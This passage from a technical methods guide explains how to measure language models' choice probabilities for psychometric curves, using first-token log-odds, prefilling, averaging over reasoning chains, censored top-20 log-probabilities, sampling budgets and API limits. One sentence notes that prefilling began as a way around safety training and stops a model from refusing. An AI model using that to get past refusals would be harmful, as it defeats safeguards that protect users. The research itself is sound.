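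In *Look at the Text* (April 2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether first-token or written answers change more when the prompt changes. They repeatedly shuffled the options and calculated the entropy of the chosen content, which is zero if the choice never changes. Gemma 7B had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, and its entropy was 0.87 bits for first-token answers and 0.56 bits for written ones. Mistral 7B v0.2 had a mismatch rate of 10.2%, and its entropy was 0.52 bits for both. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, written answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. When a model has a high mismatch rate, its order bias may therefore be larger at the first token than in its written answers.

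Some of the mismatch came from formatting. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probability-based answers slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written ones.

Newer models also often begin their replies with something other than a label. Cappelletti and colleagues found that the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid option letter 85.9% of the time for Qwen2 7B, but only 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet choosing the most probable of the four letters gave Llama 3.1 an accuracy of 63.1%, far above chance. The probabilities of unlikely tokens can thus contain a good deal of information about the answer, but their log-odds need not equal those of the written reply.

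*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when Gemma 4 31B writes out its reasoning, it puts nearly all its probability on one opening token, but forcing it to start with another hardly changes how often it reaches the correct answer. In such replies, the first token mostly reflects how the model tends to begin. The prompt also matters. Kumaran and colleagues got direct answers from the smaller Gemma 4 12B by asking for a single letter or word.

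The simplest check is to have the model write greedy replies to a sample of items at every stimulus strength and compare each reply with the sign of the log-odds. Greedy replies are better here than sampled ones, which can differ from the most probable answer even when nothing is wrong. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) works this out formally.

### Prefilling, constraining and scoring whole answers

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply so that the next token should be the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues used the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" with eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the prefill raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3% and accuracy from 63.1% to 68.4%. It also made misread letters less likely. Their figures imply that about 42 different tokens followed a valid first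 letter without the prefill, and about 5 with it. Using the prompt to ask for a letter improved accuracy less, and less consistently.

Prefilling worked less well for some models and tasks. Even with a prefill, Phi-4 began with a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, the prefill lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%. The answer mass therefore still needs checking after a prefill. Cappelletti and colleagues also found that prefilled first-token answers were often as accurate as free replies, but the MMLU table above shows that the two methods can be similarly accurate and still give different answers.

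Prefilling, which originated as a way around safety training, also changes what the experiment measures, because the model can no longer refuse or reason before answering. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so a curve fitted to prefilled answers on those questions would describe choices that its users never saw. The prefill's wording may also shift the criterion. "My answer is" and "The fuller jar is" could give different PSEs, which the researcher can test by fitting a curve for each.

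Constraining the first output token to A or B only renormalises P(A) and P(B), so the answer log-odds stay the same. In the example at the start of this section, a constrained model would answer A 65% of the time, although A makes up 89% of the answers it would write freely. The constraint guarantees a valid letter but hides the low answer mass that would have warned the researcher.

A third remedy is to score the text of each answer instead of a label. *JET* (2026) supplies the answer token by token after the marker that opens the model's reply and records each token's probability. For the sentences "Jar A holds more beans" and "Jar B holds more beans", the first word has the same probability and cancels from the log-odds. This leaves the difference in log-probability at the letter, plus any difference over the words that follow. Scoring these sentences is therefore nearly the same as prefilling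 "Jar", and it covers only one of the many ways the model could phrase its answer.

Whole-answer scores can also be biased. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes scores that favour one label on nearly every item and so hide the evidence the model has. It recommends checking the distribution of predictions and, if nearly all of them fall on one label, fitting an offset on a small set of unlabelled items. Like batch calibration, this offset may remove a bias that the experiment was meant to measure.

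### Averaging over chains of reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer token depends on the reasoning it has just written. After a chain of reasoning that ends "so jar A has more", the model will almost certainly write A. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that written reasoning generally made the output distribution more concentrated. A probability of 0.99 at this point indicates that the answer follows from the chain, but not how often the model would write such a chain.

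The quantity comparable to a person's choice probability is the average over chains:

P(A) = Σ P(chain) × P(A | chain)

*ThoughtProbe* (2025) writes out the same two factors for a single chain. Summing over all possible chains is infeasible, but sampled chains already occur in proportion to their probability, so a plain average of P(A | chain) over the sample estimates the sum. Weighting each chain by its probability again would give likely chains too much weight.

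Suppose a model writes ten chains for the same pair of jars. Seven end in A, with a probability of 0.99 for A, and three end in B, with a probability of 0.01 for A. The average is

(7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.696.

The model chooses A about 70% of the time, although each reading looks certain. A researcher who read only one chain per item would estimate the probability of A as 0.99 or 0.01. Greedy decoding doesn't solve this, because it follows one chain and, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, discards the others no matter how much probability they have.

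The researcher should average probabilities over chains, even though the previous section recommended averaging log-odds over the two option orders. This is because the researcher introduces the option order and wants to cancel its effect, whereas the choice of chain is part of how the model arrives at its answer. In this example, the mean log-odds are 0.4 × ln 99 = 1.84, which correspond to a probability of 0.86. If each chain were more certain, at 0.9999 or 0.0001, the mean log-odds would correspond to 0.98, while the average probability would still be 0.70. Least squares on the log-odds of single chains has the same problem, so fractional regression is safer.

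Token probabilities also lose most of their advantage over counting. In the example, the variance of one sampled answer is 0.212, of which 0.202 comes from differences between chains. With ten chains, the standard error is 0.142 using the probabilities and 0.145 counting the written answers. The number of chains therefore determines the precision, as it does when only sampled text is available.

When a model samples its reasoning before answering, its log-odds value varies across repeats of the same prompt, which doesn't happen with direct answers. This variation resembles a person's internal noise more closely than the random draw of an answer token does. It also makes the double-pass experiment useful again. One chain per item mixes differences between chains with differences between items, but two independent chains per item are enough to begin separating them.

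Some ways of combining chains change the curve. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes self-consistency as sampling several chains and taking the majority answer. If each chain ends in A with probability 0.70, a majority of 11 chains favours A about 92% of the time, so the curve becomes steeper. Another method keeps only chains whose tokens have high probabilities. The same paper found that much of what this filter detects is chain length. If chains are longer when the jars are nearly equal, the filter would remove different shares of chains at different stimulus strengths.

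### Closing or cutting the reasoning

Researchers often avoid sampling reasoning chains by suppressing or interrupting the reasoning. Laubrock supplied an empty reasoning block, which measures the model's answer without written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues cut Gemini Flash 3's reasoning at 90% of its length, because the model's log-odds saturate once it has stated an answer. This measures the answer the model gives when forced to stop at that point, which still depends on the particular chain.

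Either reading may differ from how the deployed model behaves, just as a person's first impression of which of two jars holds more beans may differ from their count. Kumaran and colleagues report that accuracy at the 90% cut did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. That supports their choice of cut, but equal accuracy doesn't rule out different answers or a different PSE.

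The meaning of a cut also depends on when the model settles on its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three models after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded the probability of the most likely answer. When gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems, this probability was mostly near either its value without reasoning or its final value. The largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They kept only problems that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and on which reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5, so these jumps may be less typical of easy comparisons.

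The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning in many of Gemma 4 26B's solutions, but after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. A cut at 40% would therefore usually come after the jump for Gemma 4 and before it for gpt-oss, so the difference between their curves would partly reflect the timing of the cut.

Models also change their answers briefly. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced three Qwen3 models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then returned to its earlier value within a few sentences about three times per chain. Forcing an answer at several neighbouring points is therefore more informative than forcing it at only one.

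A model may also keep reasoning when forced to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes replies in which the model resumes its calculation when asked for the result. In a psychometric experiment, such replies might be most common when the two stimuli are nearly equal, so their share at each stimulus strength should appear beside the curve.

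### Whether early readings predict the final answer

The evidence varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to choose among four options at different points in their reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers predicted the final ones well from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their predictive accuracy started near chance and improved gradually.

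Datta and colleagues found that on about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer given without reasoning stayed the same throughout the reasoning, once brief changes were smoothed out. Averaged over all their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, but that average includes a tool-selection task in which answers almost never changed.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events in a few words. When forced to answer before reasoning, the model mostly gave the same answer as it would after reasoning, so they conclude that its forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Reasoning still improved accuracy slightly.

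Other results suggest that models settle on an answer later. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), when models ended with the correct answer, they already had it after the first step in fewer than 5% of cases. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined only image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning. In 33.8% of these errors, the option the model finally chose was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, it took its lasting lead later. The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement between studies, since a model can recall a fact at once but may need to write out a calculation.

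A reading without reasoning can match the answers chosen after reasoning on every item tested and still give the wrong curve. In the original jar task, the direct answers have a slope of 0.1 and a PSE of +4 beans. Suppose that after reasoning, the same model's averaged answers have a slope of 1 and a PSE of zero. At differences of −20, −10, +10 and +20 beans, the model favours the same jar with or without reasoning. But with 2 extra beans in jar A, it would choose A 45% of the time without reasoning and 88% of the time with it. Testing whether the two readings are interchangeable therefore requires items close to equality and several reasoning chains for each.

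## Estimating the curve from sampled text alone

As of late 2026, many of the strongest commercial models no longer return token probabilities. To fit a psychometric curve to one of them, a researcher has to sample answers and count them, as in an experiment with human subjects. Counting takes far more requests than reading log-odds, and it gives little information where the model is nearly certain.

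### What the major APIs return

A researcher who runs an open-weight model locally can read the probability of every token. Commercial APIs return probabilities for at most a short list of the most probable tokens at each position, and many return only text.

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* allows requests for the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens per position and temperatures from 0 to 2, but not every model supports these settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they still return log-probabilities for answers without reasoning. OpenAI doesn't confirm this for each model, but a test request would check it. GPT-6.2 followed on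 17 November, and its entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention log-probabilities.

Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). They later disappeared from newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, still received them from Gemini 2.5 Flash and was told that their absence from the 3.X models was intended. Where Gemini does return log-probabilities, the limit is again 20 tokens, according to the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models.

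Anthropic's *Class*, the reference page for requests in its Ruby library, lists no parameter for log-probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set a temperature or prefill the reply, and users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Token probabilities | Adjustable temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run locally | All tokens | Yes |
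| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without reasoning | Up to 20 per position | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 per position | Yes |
| Gemini 3 series | None | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None | No |

A request can also succeed without doing what the researcher asked. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, silently ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7, so a researcher could report answers as greedy when the model had sampled them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that log-probabilities came back empty whenever the request required a fixed JSON format.

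### Answers missing from a top-20 list

When B is not in the list, its probability is at most that of the last token listed, and at most the probability left over after adding up the whole list. Suppose A has a probability of 0.97, the 20th and last token has 0.0008, and the 20 tokens add up to 0.995, leaving 0.005. B then has at most 0.0008, so the log-odds of A are at least ln(0.97/0.0008) = 7.1 nats. If B has three spellings and all are missing, the upper bound on B rises to 0.0024 and the lower bound on the log-odds falls to 6.0 nats. Missing spellings of A don't weaken the lower bound, since they could only raise the log-odds. If both answers are missing, the list gives no information about their ratio.

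Statisticians call such values censored. Treating the limit as a measurement makes the curve too shallow, and so does dropping the item. For example, if the log-odds at one stimulus strength average 6 nats with a standard deviation of 3 between items, and B drops off the list whenever they exceed 7, then B is missing for 37% of the items. Dropping those items lowers the average to 4.2 nats, and filling in the limit lowers it to 5.2.

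The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, instead uses the probability that a value lies beyond its limit. With μ_i = β(x_i − α) and limits c_i, the log-likelihood has three kinds of terms:

- both answers listed: log[ φ((L_i − μ_i)/σ) / σ ]
- B missing, so L_i is above c_i: log Φ((μ_i − c_i)/σ)
- A missing, so L_i is below c_i: log Φ((c_i − μ_i)/σ)

Maximising their sum gives α, β and σ. The result depends on assuming that the deviations between items are normal, because the fit uses that assumption to estimate how far beyond the limits the missing values lie.

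Fractional regression avoids most of the problem when estimating a PSE. In the example with one missing spelling, A's share of the pair is between 0.9992 and 1, and any value in that range gives practically the same curve.

### How many replies a probability needs

With text alone, the researcher estimates p, the probability of A, from its share among n replies. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about

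1 / √(n p(1 − p)).

| Probability of A | Log-odds (nats) | Replies needed for a standard error of 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 156 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2,525 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 25,025 |

In the jar task, 0.2 nats correspond to 2 beans. If all n replies are A, the formula fails, and the data give only an upper limit on q, the probability of B. The largest q that would still produce no B at least 5% of the time solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n. After 100 replies of A, B has a probability of at most about 0.03, so the log-odds are at least 3.5 nats. Ten times as many replies raise this lower limit on the log-odds by only 2.3 nats.

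Short replies are cheap, and OpenAI lets a single request produce up to 128 of them, but replies become expensive when the model reasons first. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so sampling 2,500 replies for one item, each with 500 tokens of reasoning, costs $12.50.

Raising the temperature can reduce the number of replies needed for extreme items. At T = 2, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.91, and about 1,200 replies measure the item's original log-odds as precisely as 2,525 did at T = 1. But items with probabilities near one half need four times as many replies, and the model may produce more invalid answers.

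Where a model supports it, OpenAI's logit bias setting can reduce the number of replies needed even further by adding a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling. If an item's log-odds are 4.6 nats in favor of A, adding 4.6 to B's logit makes the two answers equally likely, and 100 replies are enough. The researcher then adds the 4.6 nats back to the estimate. Every spelling of B needs the same addition. OpenAI warns that the effect varies between models, so the researcher should first check on a balanced item that adding 1 nat at T = 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

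These calculations assume that repeated replies are independent, but a watermark might make them dependent. Anthropic describes Claude's text watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. According to the machine learning author Raschka, a secret key and the preceding tokens influence the random draw of each new token. Repeated prompts that end in the same tokens might therefore receive related draws. In the extreme case, an answer would appear in every reply even though its probability is only 0.65. A researcher can test for this possibility by changing an irrelevant phrase just before the answer and checking whether the replies vary more.

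### More items or more repeats

For m items with n replies each, the variance of the mean probability at one stimulus strength is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mn),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across items and E denotes their average. With a fixed total of mn replies, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides them. The first term shrinks only when there are more items, so one reply to each of many items is the best division. The table uses the earlier example with σ = 3 nats, in which the two variances at the PSE were 0.135 and 0.115.

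| Items | Replies per item | Standard error of the mean probability | In beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 2 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.031 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.061 | 5 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.184 | 16 |

Repeats make sense when new items are expensive, for example because someone has to write each one by hand. If a new item costs C times as much as a reply, the best number of replies per item is

n = √( C · E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) ),

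or about 5 in this example if C is 25.

Two replies per item, as in the double-pass experiment, give slightly less precision than one, but the share of items whose replies disagree, D, estimates 2E[p(1 − p)]. If every item has the same slope a, the mean curve climbs at a rate of a · E[p(1 − p)] at T = 1, so

a = 2 × (rise in mean probability per bean) / D.

In the example, the mean probability rises by 0.0115 per bean at the PSE and 23% of the pairs disagree. These two values recover the slope of 0.1 nats per bean. A researcher can therefore estimate the slope of individual items without token probabilities. At a different sampling temperature T, the same calculation gives a/T.

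### Choosing the next stimulus

Testing strengths at which the answer is informative also reduces the number of replies needed. Suppose two curves are equally plausible, both with a slope of 0.1 nats per bean, but with PSEs of −10 and +10 beans. With equal jars, they predict A with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so a single reply of A raises the probability of the curve with the lower PSE from 50% to 73%. With 60 extra beans in jar A, the predictions are 0.999 and 0.993, so a reply of A barely changes the probability of either curve.

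Bayesian adaptive methods extend this reasoning to a grid of candidate curves. Before each trial, the program calculates the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the curve, that would remain after a reply to each possible stimulus. It presents the stimulus with the lowest value. After the reply, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that reply under the candidate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The psi method (Kontsevich and Tyler, 1999) does this for the threshold and slope. QUEST+ (Watson, 2017) also covers other parameters, such as the lapse rate, and tasks with more than two responses. For a logistic curve without lapses, the best two strengths for estimating the PSE and slope together are those where A has a probability of about 18% and 82%, which are −11 and +19 beans in the original jar task.

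With a language model, each trial should use a new item. Repeating one item estimates only that item's PSE, which in the example with σ = 3 nats is typically about 30 beans from the average.

The methods also work poorly when answers are nearly deterministic, which is common. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) let models choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. Five of nine post-trained models took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of trials where its expected value was higher, and in 0.2% to 10.0% of trials where it was lower. In a stock-trading version with two models, choices varied appreciably in only one condition.

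When a model switches abruptly from one answer to the other, an adaptive procedure quickly finds the switching point, but its slope estimate drifts toward the steepest curve in its grid of candidates. Because that estimate depends on the grid, only a lower limit on the slope is worth reporting. If the model makes a consistent mistake on some items, a procedure without a lapse rate can also settle on the wrong switching point.

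If each template switches sharply from B to A, the researcher can find the switch by repeatedly halving the range. Seven requests are enough to locate it among 127 consecutive bean counts. Repeating the search for 50 templates gives 50 switching points, whose mean estimates the PSE and whose standard deviation estimates σ/a. With σ/a = 30 beans, the mean has a standard error of 4.2 beans. The search assumes that each template switches only once, which the researcher can check with a few extra requests at bean counts far from the switch.

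### Stated confidence and ratings

If an API allows a temperature of 0, greedy answers to many items give a curve whose slope reflects differences between the items. Some researchers instead ask the model for a graded response in words, with a question such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?", which seems to let one reply replace many sampled choices.

Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which token likelihoods separated correct from wrong answers better than confidence stated in words did. He also says that methods of eliciting confidence, including the one in *Just Ask for Calibration*, improve calibration. Both can be true because, as noted earlier, confidence can be well calibrated without varying from item to item.

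Ratings also depend heavily on how the researcher collects them, so a slope fitted to them reflects the prompt as much as the model. Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted the strength of the rating as a power of the amount. When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across the nine post-trained models. When two of those models rated many amounts in one prompt, the exponents were 0.87 to 0.98. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by 15%, whereas with 0.98 it nearly doubles the rating.

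The ratings were also poor substitutes for choices. Most language models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared when they chose between gambles. A choice model based on a language model's own ratings did not reliably predict its decisions better than one based on the amounts of money.

In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked models at temperature 0 to rate from 0 to 1 how memorable words and sentences were. The ratings were essentially uncorrelated with how well people had remembered the words and sentences. After fine-tuning on about 500 words, the models' predictions explained 53% to 59% of the variance for other words, compared with 28% for a baseline that used word frequency and numbers of meanings and synonyms. This suggests that the models had useful information that was missing from their ratings, although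 the fine-tuning also taught them how to use it. Memorability is an especially hard case, since people's judgments of how memorable a sentence is correlate only weakly (0.24) with actual memory. The models did better at estimating how long people's eyes rest on each word. Their ratings explained 27% of the variance in that task without training examples.

A researcher who still wants to use ratings can calibrate them against choices by collecting a rating and 100 sampled answers for each of perhaps 50 items across the range, then fitting a curve that converts ratings into answer shares. Ratings can then replace some of the sampling, provided the curve also predicts the answer shares for new items and new wordings.

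### Refusals, parsing and model updates

Counting answers requires a program to extract them from the text, and the program's errors distort the curve. If it misses 10% of the replies that choose A and none that choose B, the estimated log-odds of A fall by 0.11 nats and the PSE moves by about 1 bean. If it mistakes A for B at the same rate as B for A, the curve levels off before 0 and 1, which looks like a lapse rate. In Cacioli's manual check, described earlier, wordy replies accounted for 32% of the correct answers that his program had missed.

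An answer in the right format can also be meaningless. In an earlier dataset, Marks and Vollberg collected 4,800 ratings from a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their program could read 4,626 of them, but in 191 of those the model had repeated the amount in the question. Removing these and other suspect ratings hardly changed the result. A similar problem would occur in the jar task if a model asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 repeated the "100" from the question.

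Refusals and unreadable replies need their own count at every stimulus strength. Like missing answer mass, they could hide a preference for either answer, so leaving them out is harmless only if the model refuses equally often whichever answer it would otherwise give. Anthropic's API labels some refusals with a category, such as "bio", which makes them easier to count.

A model can also change during the experiment. OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an error in how they encoded images and recommended that users rerun evaluations with image inputs. The names stayed the same, so a curve fitted to dot-cloud data from both before and after the fix would mix results from two different systems.

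OpenAI's responses include a "system fingerprint" for tracking changes to the backend. A more direct check is to rerun a few balanced items every day. With about 130 replies per day, a change of 0.5 nats between two days is two standard errors. Researchers should also present the stimulus strengths in random order over the whole period. If they test 80 beans on Monday and 120 on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the number of beans.

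### A trial run on an open model

Before using a sampling procedure on a closed model, a researcher can test it on an open one, where the correct probabilities are available. The test compares two curves from the same prompts, one based on the answer log-odds and the other on sampled replies, parsed with the same program that will be used for the closed model.

Because both curves use the same items, the differences between items largely cancel in the comparison. With 100 items at the PSE, 20 replies to each and σ = 3 nats, the two mean probabilities should differ by only about 0.008, or 0.7 beans. Either estimate alone would have a standard error of more than 3 beans as a measurement of the average item. For a single item with k replies of A out of n, the quantity

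(k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

should average zero across items and have a variance of about 1, leaving aside items on which the model is almost certain.

The way the curves differ can suggest the cause. If the sampled curve is steeper by a constant factor, the software may be using a default temperature below 1. If only the less likely answers disappear, top-p sampling may be discarding them. A sideways shift suggests that the parser is biased towards one answer, or that the model often opens with a phrase and then gives answers that don't match the first-token probabilities.

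The researcher can then hide part of the open model's output to imitate each kind of API. Keeping only the top 20 tokens tests the Tobit fit, and keeping only two replies per item tests whether the disagreement formula recovers the slope. The open model should answer in a similar way to the closed one, because a test on single-letter replies gives little assurance about a model that reasons for 500 tokens first. If the closed model reasons first, the open model should too, with its correct probabilities averaged over many separate chains.
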